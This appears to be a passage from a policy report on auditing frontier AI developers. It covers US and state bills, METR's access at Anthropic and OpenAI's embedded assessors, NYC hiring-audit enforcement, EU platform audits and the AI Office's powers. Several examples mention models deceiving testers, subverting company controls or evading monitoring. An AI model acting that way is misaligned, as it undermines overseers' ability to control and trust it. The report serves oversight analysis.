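The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives entitles both compliance auditors and IVOs to timely access to records, personnel and systems. It does not mention model weights or versions without safeguards. An IVO could easily argue that it needs to see how the model behaves without safeguards to judge how much they achieve. A compliance auditor would find it harder to justify access to the weights for a task such as checking a test date. The bill calls for rules on the minimum requirements for adequacy assessments, which the Under Secretary could use to settle many of these disputes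 in advance.

Developers may impose security measures on both compliance auditors and IVOs, but they have more freedom with compliance auditors. They can stop a compliance auditor from taking notes, making copies or keeping documents, and require it to read everything on site. Measures imposed on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

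An IVO must report limits on its access, but a compliance auditor has to report only its method and the nature of the information it reviewed. If a developer withheld its incident log, the compliance auditor could list what it read without mentioning that the log was missing. The bill should require both IVOs and compliance auditors to report what they asked for and did not get.

Restrictions on an auditor's notes could also make a compliance audit impossible to check later. An IVO must keep its full report and the supporting material for at least five years, but for a compliance audit, only the developer has to keep the unredacted report, and nobody has to keep the auditor's working papers. An official who later doubted the audit might have to ask the developer for the evidence.

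| Who | Compliance audit | Adequacy report |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary | Redacted copy, plus the unredacted original of anything the developer redacted for publication | Full report at the same time as the developer; supporting material on request |
| U.S. attorney general | Redacted copy | Redacted copy; full report and supporting material on request |
| State attorneys general who opt in | Redacted copy | Redacted copy, and possibly the full report |
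| Public | Summary and redacted copy | Summary and redacted copy |

The drafting is inconsistent in two places. One clause on compliance audits entitles the Under Secretary to only a redacted report on request, while the general clause on redactions requires the developer to send the unredacted version. The general clause probably prevails in practice, since it would otherwise be pointless, but a developer could dispute this. For adequacy reports, one clause gives state attorneys general a redacted copy, while another lets them opt in to receiving the complete reports that go to the Under Secretary. This leaves it unclear which version a state official would have when deciding whether to sue.

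The bill lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and their own "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last ground is worryingly broad because an adequacy report is mostly about those mechanisms. The bill limits redactions in adequacy reports to what is reasonably necessary, but its clause on compliance audits has no such limit.

If federal or state officials think a redaction in an adequacy report goes too far, they can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide and can examine the full text in private. Journalists, researchers and residents cannot request a review. They also cannot get the reports or their supporting material through the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts both, so they would have to rely on an official to notice that a developer had redacted too much.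 The bill has no similar review procedure for compliance audits.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Two large developers have already let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives the company's reason as a conflict between accountability and secrecy. Some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions.

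The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look 'Under the Hood'* (Syzov, 2026) describes the access Anthropic has given six METR researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

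Anthropic had broader rights over the study that METR published three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

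Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's attempt to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

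Readers can check part of this because METR published an estimate based on benchmark scores, which came to 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. But they cannot judge how METR weighed the hidden evidence, some of which, it says, had several plausible interpretations. They have to trust METR's judgment, and its candour about the redactions helps them decide how far to do so but does not replace the evidence.

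On 27 November, Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on behalf of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which he chairs. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

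Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it private. This seems right in principle. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee's members and staff would be less careful with research secrets than a handful of METR employees, but a supervised reading room would address much of that concern. The larger problem is that Anthropic made the decision alone. The FRONTIER Act would give at least one public official the full text of an adequacy report whether or not the developer agreed.

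### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. The programme that followed in November is narrower, and safety researchers say in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that it falls far short of the promise.

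OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run.
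- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's task is closer to consultancy than to an audit. The other evaluators could produce findings that embarrass OpenAI, but their scope is limited. For example, METR's first assessment would not cover misbehavior by a model in a smaller training run.

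Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI had to approve these staff, who will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from training and testing. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which the FRONTIER Act does not require compliance auditors to do.

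OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction is serious because many of the dangers that Apollo describes arise before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had deceived its testers, the public would not learn of it from the report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access and redactions to that committee, but no public official is part of the process.

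Under a different restriction, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can report this if logs show the gap, but without logs it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company the most control where written evidence is missing and interviews are most useful. A better rule would let the assessor publish what several employees had said separately, alongside the company's reply.

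OpenAI may request redactions of evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask the assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense while the company fixes a weakness that attackers could use, but a long one could mean the report appears after a newer model has replaced the one it assesses. A fixed maximum, such as the 90 days that security researchers commonly allow for fixing software flaws, would prevent this.

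### Withdrawing access, and California's proposal

Neither company has to continue its arrangement. Anthropic compares its own to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff to act as a real check. More money could partly fix the staffing problem, but METR's authority would still be revocable because it depends on Anthropic's consent.

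METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. A developer therefore cannot pressure it by threatening to withhold fees, but could still threaten to end the access it needs for its work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and an assessor hoping to be invited back has some reason to be gentle in its first report. Developers do sometimes refuse access. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

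A statute can remove that choice. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to request access to models. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers now want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The proposal, reported on 8 December, goes much further than the law the state adopted in September, which does not require developers to engage an IVO.

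Auditors based permanently inside the company could watch a training run as it happened, instead of reconstructing it a year later from the surviving records. A common risk is that they would grow close to the staff they examine. A legal right to be in the building is also not enough, because the company could still limit what auditors see. Transluce's staff will be in OpenAI's building, for example, but OpenAI will still decide which further models and records they see.

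The private agreements therefore show California's legislators which terms to settle in the statute. Auditors should be able to choose their own samples from complete logs and examine unreleased models. They should publish any refusal of access, and a public official should receive the full report and decide disputes over redactions. The law should also require a developer to show good cause before excluding an individual auditor, and to accept a replacement without delay. Without these terms, a company could comply with the law and still keep auditors away from anything important.

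## Detecting non-compliance: results from New York City and the EU's platform audits

An auditor with full access can discover that a developer skipped a test, but only if the developer has hired an auditor. When a company ignores the audit requirement or leaves an incident out of its reports, officials have to find out some other way. Two older audit laws, one for hiring software in New York City and one for the largest online platforms in the EU, have been in force long enough to show how well officials do this.

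### How officials learn of a breach

| Channel | What officials can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register of covered companies | Who owes an audit, and whose is late | Companies that never register |
| Inspection | What the records and staff reveal that day | Anything the inspectors did not ask for |
| Complaint | What an outsider noticed | Breaches that outsiders cannot see |
| Incident report | What the developer admits went wrong | Incidents the developer overlooks or decides not to count |
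| Whistleblower | What staff know and the company has kept quiet | What staff are afraid to report |

Suppose again that a developer releases a model without running the biological weapons test it promised. A register would not reveal this, and a complaint is unlikely because nobody using the model could tell. Inspectors would find out if they asked for the model's test records. The staff who should have run the test would know within days that it had been skipped.

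Illinois will use most of these channels. Developers must register with state regulators, according to Latham & Watkins, and the state must set up a way for the public to report incidents.

### Incident reports

Illinois gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives it 15 days. Both states cut the limit to 24 hours for emergencies. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

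If engineers found good evidence on 1 March that a model had evaded the company's monitoring, and confirmed it on 20 March, Illinois would expect a report by 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, and report it on 4 April. Early reports will contain more mistakes, but developers can correct them later, and officials who hear about a dangerous model five weeks after the first evidence have lost the chance to limit the damage.

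The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require a death or injury. The San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators removed a duty to report stolen code unless the theft led to physical harm. If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's network without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone would probably not count.

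### Whom California's whistleblower rules leave out

Staff can report what their company does not, if they can do so without losing their jobs. The whistleblower protections in California's frontier AI law cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This leaves out contractors, freelancers, temporary workers, board members and most employees. An early draft covered all employees, contractors, officers and board members, but the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments narrowing it in the first week of September 2025. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting every employee, as well as contractors and third parties.

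In the biological weapons example, this law wouldn't protect an outside contractor who was supposed to run the test, or an engineer who prepared the release and noticed that the test results were missing. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if they reported this to the authorities, because it covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, and a large developer that ignores its own framework violates the law. But the general law wouldn't protect the contractor, or an engineer who reports a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule, such as a test that is far too easy.

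The San Francisco Public Press also seems too pessimistic in reading the frontier AI law as protecting most reports only after harm has occurred. The statute protects a safety employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, and a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. But the employee must link the problem to a possible disaster on the scale that Illinois also calls catastrophic, which would be hard to do with only one missing test as evidence.

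Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the law, defends the narrow coverage, arguing that if too many people qualify, some will abuse the protection and companies will lose trade secrets. But the law protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not leaks to the press or a competitor. Adding contractors would mostly let more people talk to officials.

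The threat of losing money can also keep people quiet. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff risked losing all their equity in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The California law protects salary and benefits but does not mention equity.

New York relies on its existing labour law, which protects workers who reasonably believe their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law covers former employees and individual contractors, so its protection is considerably wider on this point. Illinois has written its own protections for employees and requires confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster.

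### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

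The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool recommends 50% of male applicants for interview and 35% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.35/0.5, or 0.7. American employment officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

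Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two companies using identical software can therefore have different duties. A company that lets the score decide who gets an interview needs an audit, while one that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may not. Rejected applicants cannot tell whether an audit was required.

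To test what job applicants could find, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, with only 11 employers publishing both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12.

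These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might be hiding an audit with a bad result, or have posted one on a page that the students missed. Some employers would have sent their notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply, because they cannot tell which of the others the law covers.

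The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, which is lawful and may be what some legislators wanted.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down. A company lawyer might reasonably conclude that withholding such an audit would cost less than publishing it. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a much larger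 discrimination case.

The sample came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell students, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. It also took place only a few months after the law came into force. Neither limit affects its main finding, which follows from how the law defines coverage.

### The state's audit of the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement, and its legal powers should let it answer questions that students cannot. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an examination of the department's first two years of enforcement.

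The state auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state auditors also re-examined 32 companies whose published bias audits the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem among the 32, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

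The Comptroller's office does not enforce the law, and a proper investigation might find that some of the 17 were not violations. If all 17 were violations, though, the department missed at least 16 of them in documents it had chosen to check. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could ask the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

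Even this comparison covered only the more cooperative employers. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. A company that had ignored the law from the start could not have appeared on them.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find the rest. It received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), and did not check whether its intake system was working. The test calls suggest that it was not, since three quarters of them never reached the department. Staff sent callers to other agencies and told one to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, so a manager who looked for such complaints would have found almost none and might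 have concluded that employers were complying.

Better telephone routing would not have solved the problem, because before calling, an applicant has to know that software was involved, that it influenced the decision enough for the law to apply, and that the employer has no valid audit. The notice is supposed to tell applicants that software was involved, but an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send one, which makes the complaint system least effective against such employers.

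The department could have looked for violations itself. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it could enforce the law proactively and rarely did. The Comptroller's reading is more convincing, since the department had reviewed the 32 companies on its own initiative. Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The department could have searched a list of employers and software vendors already facing federal discrimination cases for leads, as the auditors did.

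The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It had few working ways to find violations, so its lack of evidence is a weak sign that employers were complying. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking and regular use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. These steps would have done the most to find employers that had published nothing.

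The department has since gained more money and staff. WilmerHale describes a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. With more analysts, the department could check employers directly instead of waiting for complaints, although it also has many other laws to enforce.

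### Platform audits in the EU

In New York, it was unclear which companies the law covered. The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem because the European Commission names the online platforms and search engines that fall under the Act's strictest rules, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to have an independent audit at least once a year.

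The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, the same firm cannot do the audits for more than ten years in a row, and the auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months. The opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). An auditor that cannot judge part of the platform's conduct must explain why. If the opinion is not "positive", the auditor recommends corrections, and the platform has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal in writing.

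Nineteen services published their first audit reports in late 2024, and Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of them. Auditors were much more lenient on the most important duties, in Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Only X received a negative opinion on either article, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Both counts can be correct because an auditor can fail a platform on a narrow duty, such as how users report illegal content, and still accept its account of its largest risks.

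In the second round of audits, a year later, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, which covers 23 services. KPMG audits some of these services.

When auditors examined systemic risk, they mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and whether its paperwork linked each risk to a precaution. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found little sign that they questioned the platforms' conclusions. In the terms used for AI, they did something close to a compliance audit when the duty called for an adequacy assessment.

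The EU audits also let the platforms interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta said EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's definition starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block within the relevant country. Holznagel calls that surprisingly friendly to offenders, but EY did not say whether it was good enough. Publishing the definition is still useful because the public can now dispute it.

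The audits included little testing, particularly of the recommendation algorithms that decide what users see. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated in reports that they were giving no opinion on the design, operation and monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. An equivalent AI audit would give no opinion on the model. Auditors can fairly say that the law is vague and that there are no agreed benchmarks for systemic risk. But the Act requires them to have the technical skill to audit algorithms and gives them access to the relevant data, so if they can't form a view, few others outside the company will be able to.

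### Opinions withheld during investigations

Many auditors gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, EY withheld its conclusions on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG did something similar for TikTok. The auditors' industry group had advised this, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor had not seen.

That is a weak reason for silence, because an auditor can always give an opinion on the evidence it has and state that officials may know more. EY also wrote that Meta had cooperated fully with its requests, so a lack of access was not the problem. Albert suggests that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. That fear is understandable, but when auditors stay silent, the public loses an independent check where it has most reason to want one.

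X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give opinions on duties under investigation, and some were negative. It reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation contributed to systemic risk. X said it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required.

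For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group, and BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some audit laws require companies to rotate auditors. Still, the change replaced a critical opinion one year with no opinion the next, and nothing in Article 37 prevented it.

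### Did an audit lead to a case or a fine?

There is no public sign that an audit prompted any Commission investigation or fine, and the dates make it unlikely in the best-known cases. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, after an investigation that began in 2023, before any auditor had reported. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to control sales of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). That investigation began in March 2024. The Commission began investigating Temu, another online marketplace, in October 2024, when the strictest rules had applied to the company for only a few weeks.

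Temu's case led to a corrective plan as well as a €200 million fine. Under the plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026, Temu will analyse the risks specific to its platform and examine whether its recommendation system spreads illegal goods. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

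EY's audits of Meta could have contributed more on two matters that the Commission has since acted on. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). In the first round of audits, EY had withheld its opinion on whether Facebook was assessing and reducing its risks properly, because the Commission had opened its investigation in April 2024. EY had also skipped parts of Meta's duties on reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions. Meta has since given the Commission commitments to make both easier, as the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments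 under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* records.

The audits may have helped officials in ways that outsiders cannot see. The European Commission receives the reports and can use them as background, and FTI's findings on X concern duties still under investigation when the fine was announced. But the Commission expected more when it wrote the detailed rules, which give auditors a special role in assessing compliance "early on". In the cases that led to fines, the Commission identified the problems before the auditors did.

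### Few developers, all of them known

Officials overseeing frontier AI have a much easier task than New York City's in one respect. The large developers are so few and well known that officials could check in an afternoon whether each had published an audit summary. If a company claimed that the Illinois duty did not apply, the dispute would mostly be about its revenue and the computing power it had used, and investigators could check both against accounts and data centre records. The main danger is a company that crosses the thresholds unnoticed, such as a new laboratory that trains its first large model in secret.

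The EU's platforms, however, are also few and known, and nearly all of them published audits on time. The weakness was what the reports left out. Illinois could easily have the same problem, because its developers will also choose and pay their auditors. Its auditors must state whether the developer "substantially complied", which makes it harder to avoid a conclusion, but the act should say explicitly that an open investigation is no reason to withhold one. A developer that changes auditors should also have to tell the state why, and the departing auditor should be free to give its own account.

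Null compliance could return in incident reporting, where the developer decides what counts. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of a reportable incident in any year, and would report it 60% of the time. If a year passes with no report, the chance that it had an incident anyway is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

For a developer that reports 95% of the time, the figure is about 5%. Officials who receive no reports cannot tell which kind of developer they are dealing with. To find out, they would have to check a sample of the developer's monitoring alerts for any that should have led to a report.

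Public complaints will help even less than they did in New York, since a chatbot user knows nothing about the tests a developer ran. Agencies will therefore have to rely on inspectors and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that former researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind testified at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, but the warnings it quotes are about the industry's general direction. An enforcement agency needs someone still working at the company who can say which test it skipped and when, which is a good reason to protect contractors and engineers as well as the safety team.

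The Comptroller's test calls would also be easy to copy. Someone outside the agency could send a test report through the public incident channel and see how long it takes to reach an investigator.

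## Investigating a developer: the powers of the European Commission's AI Office

If a developer of a general-purpose AI model is suspected of skipping a safety test, the European Commission alone is responsible for proving it, whereas national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's AI Office carries out the investigation, and the Commission also decides whether to impose a fine. The developer can take the case to an independent judge only after that decision.

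Articles 88 to 94 of the Act contain the investigative powers, and Article 101 covers fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

| Step | What the Commission must show | Time the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated purpose, but no suspicion of a breach | Whatever the request sets |
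| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | That its information is insufficient, or that there is a systemic risk to investigate | Whatever the access decision sets |
| Corrective measures, up to a recall (Article 93) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate; for risk mitigation, also serious concern after an evaluation | Normally at least 10 working days to comment |
| Emergency restriction (procedural rules) | An apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | No fixed minimum |
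| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | At least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

### What can start a case

The AI Office can act on its own initiative, for example after reading a news story or a developer's incident report. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. Downstream providers are companies that build somebody else's model into their own AI products.

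Article 89 gives downstream providers a right to complain if they describe the facts and explain which rule the developer broke. A medical software company could easily do this if its supplier withheld the technical documentation that the Act requires, but it would rarely know that the supplier had skipped a biological weapons test. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the complainant. It has no similar duty towards a whistleblower or a member of the public.

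A case can also start with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who serve renewable two-year terms. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model falls under the rules for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority, a justification and the relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After informing a board of member states' representatives, the Commission can then use all its investigative powers, but it isn't required to act on an alert. The panel cannot itself demand documents from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to do so if a third of its members support the request.

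In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission would rely on these alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

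### The request for information

If a whistleblower told the AI Office that a developer had released a model in the EU without the promised biological weapons test, the Commission could ask for the dated test results, the list of releases and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the developer about fines for misleading answers. The Commission does not have to show any suspicion, so it can also routinely ask every developer the same questions.

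There are limits to what the Commission can find out this way. The Digital Services Act lets it inspect a platform's premises and interview people who agree to talk, but the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models contain neither power. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission can compel a company to hand over documents and facts but not to admit an infringement. The same principle would probably apply here. If the test results do not exist, the developer can reply that it assessed the risk in another way and send whatever documents support that.

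### Why refusing to answer is punishable in itself

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, and ignoring a corrective measure (European Commission, *Article 101*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but that figure comes from a different article, which covers misleading information given to national authorities and notified bodies.

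The difference matters because a low penalty for withholding records would reward developers with something to hide. Suppose a developer has €20 billion of turnover and records that would give the Commission a 50% chance of proving a serious breach. If it hands them over, it risks a fine of up to €600 million, which is an expected fine of up to €300 million. With a 1% cap on fines for refusal, withholding them would cost at most €200 million. With a 3% cap, refusing could cost the full €600 million, and the original investigation would continue. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, but the higher cap lets the Commission fine a refusal as heavily as the breach it suspects.

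A refusal is also far easier to prove. The Commission needs little more than the request and evidence that the deadline passed without a proper answer. To punish the developer for skipping the test, the Commission has to show that the developer's risk assessment fell short of the safety duties in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. It also has to show that the developer was at least negligent, and both sides would bring experts.

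Two points remain unsettled. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it sets no rate for them and does not clearly authorise them. A very rich developer might therefore pay one fine and keep refusing. The AI Office also headed its first requests "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can ignore such a request without penalty, though any answer it gives must be accurate. A developer's lawyers would probably argue that the same rule applies under the AI Act, but the argument should fail because the Act does not distinguish simple requests from other requests.

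### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance. If the model has systemic risk, the office can also evaluate it to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the board of member states before either kind of evaluation.

The Commission can ask a developer for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, which is more than OpenAI has promised Transluce. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot learn the test questions.

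The access decision can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. This matters because an evaluator cannot complete thousands of test runs if the developer slows the connection down.

An evaluation would address only part of the whistleblower's complaint. It could show the AI Office how much the model helps someone trying to make a pathogen, but the Office would still need the documents to establish whether the company had run its own test.

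The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with the developer or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months, but the rules do not say that such a contract disqualifies anyone. This issue will come up, because the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists among the panel's members Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which is sending staff to work inside OpenAI. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can dismiss the expert because of the objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves its point, so objections should not cause much delay.

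### Dialogue, commitments and corrective measures

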